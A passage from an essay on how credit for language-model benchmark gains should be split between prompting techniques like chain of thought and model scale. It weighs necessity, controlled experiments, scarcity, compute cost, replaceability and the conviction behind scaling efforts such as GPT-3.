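A critic may object that the third position gives equal credit to everything the result required. PaLM could not have solved any of the problems without electricity or without English training text. If being necessary is enough for a share of the credit, both seem to deserve as much as the prompt.

The scores don't determine how much of the gain is due to the idea and how much to scale, so splitting the credit equally would be a convention too. Electricity was also necessary for the gain, but it was available to every model with every prompt, so it can't explain why one combination of model and prompt scored higher than another.

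Experiments can rule out some explanations. Writing dots instead of reasoning gave LaMDA 137B no benefit, so its gain from reasoning did not come from the extra tokens. On ASDiv, nearly all of PaLM's gain came from size, regardless of whether size or the technique was changed first. The view that neither the idea nor scale alone deserves credit applies only where both matter and the effect of each depends on the other, as on GSM8K.

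### Credit by scarcity, cost or replaceability

People often ask which contribution was hardest to get. By that standard, the model would get the credit in 2022, because very few organizations could train one like PaLM 540B, while anyone could write eight worked examples. By 2025, anyone could download the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, which scored slightly higher on GSM8K than PaLM 540B had with a chain of thought. A model that could reach that score was no longer scarce, even though PaLM's four scores, and the effects they measure, had not changed.

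Cost can favor either side, depending on whether one counts the money spent or the money saved. Tay and colleagues' extra training of PaLM 540B took about five days on 512 chips, or roughly 61,000 chip-hours. They estimate that it allowed a half-trained PaLM to match the fully trained one, which would save 4.4 million chip-hours. Most of the cost of the resulting model was still ordinary pretraining, so a division by spending gives nearly everything to scale. But each chip-hour of the new training replaced about 70 hours of the old kind, which is the more useful figure for someone deciding how to continue. (The estimate is rough, since they could test only three stages of the 540B model's training.)

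A contributor's replaceability depends on how long others would have taken to make the same contribution. Suppose that a technique would have arrived six months later without its inventors, and a large model two years later without its developer. The developer then brought their joint result forward by four times as much as the inventors did. This holds even if the technique tripled the model's score, because a technique's effect on the score doesn't determine how soon someone else would have found it.

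Conviction that scaling would work may have been scarcer than either techniques or compute. Gwern quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the ideas for training large networks already existed, and that the field lacked data, compute and the conviction that combining them would work. Gwern thought Google and DeepMind had the hardware, money and people to build something like GPT-3 in 2020 but didn't believe in scaling enough to try. Five months after GPT-3, he noted that no other model of its type had more than 17B parameters. He also knew of nobody who had made a numerical prediction of what would happen at GPT-3's size, so OpenAI took a risk by paying for the training.
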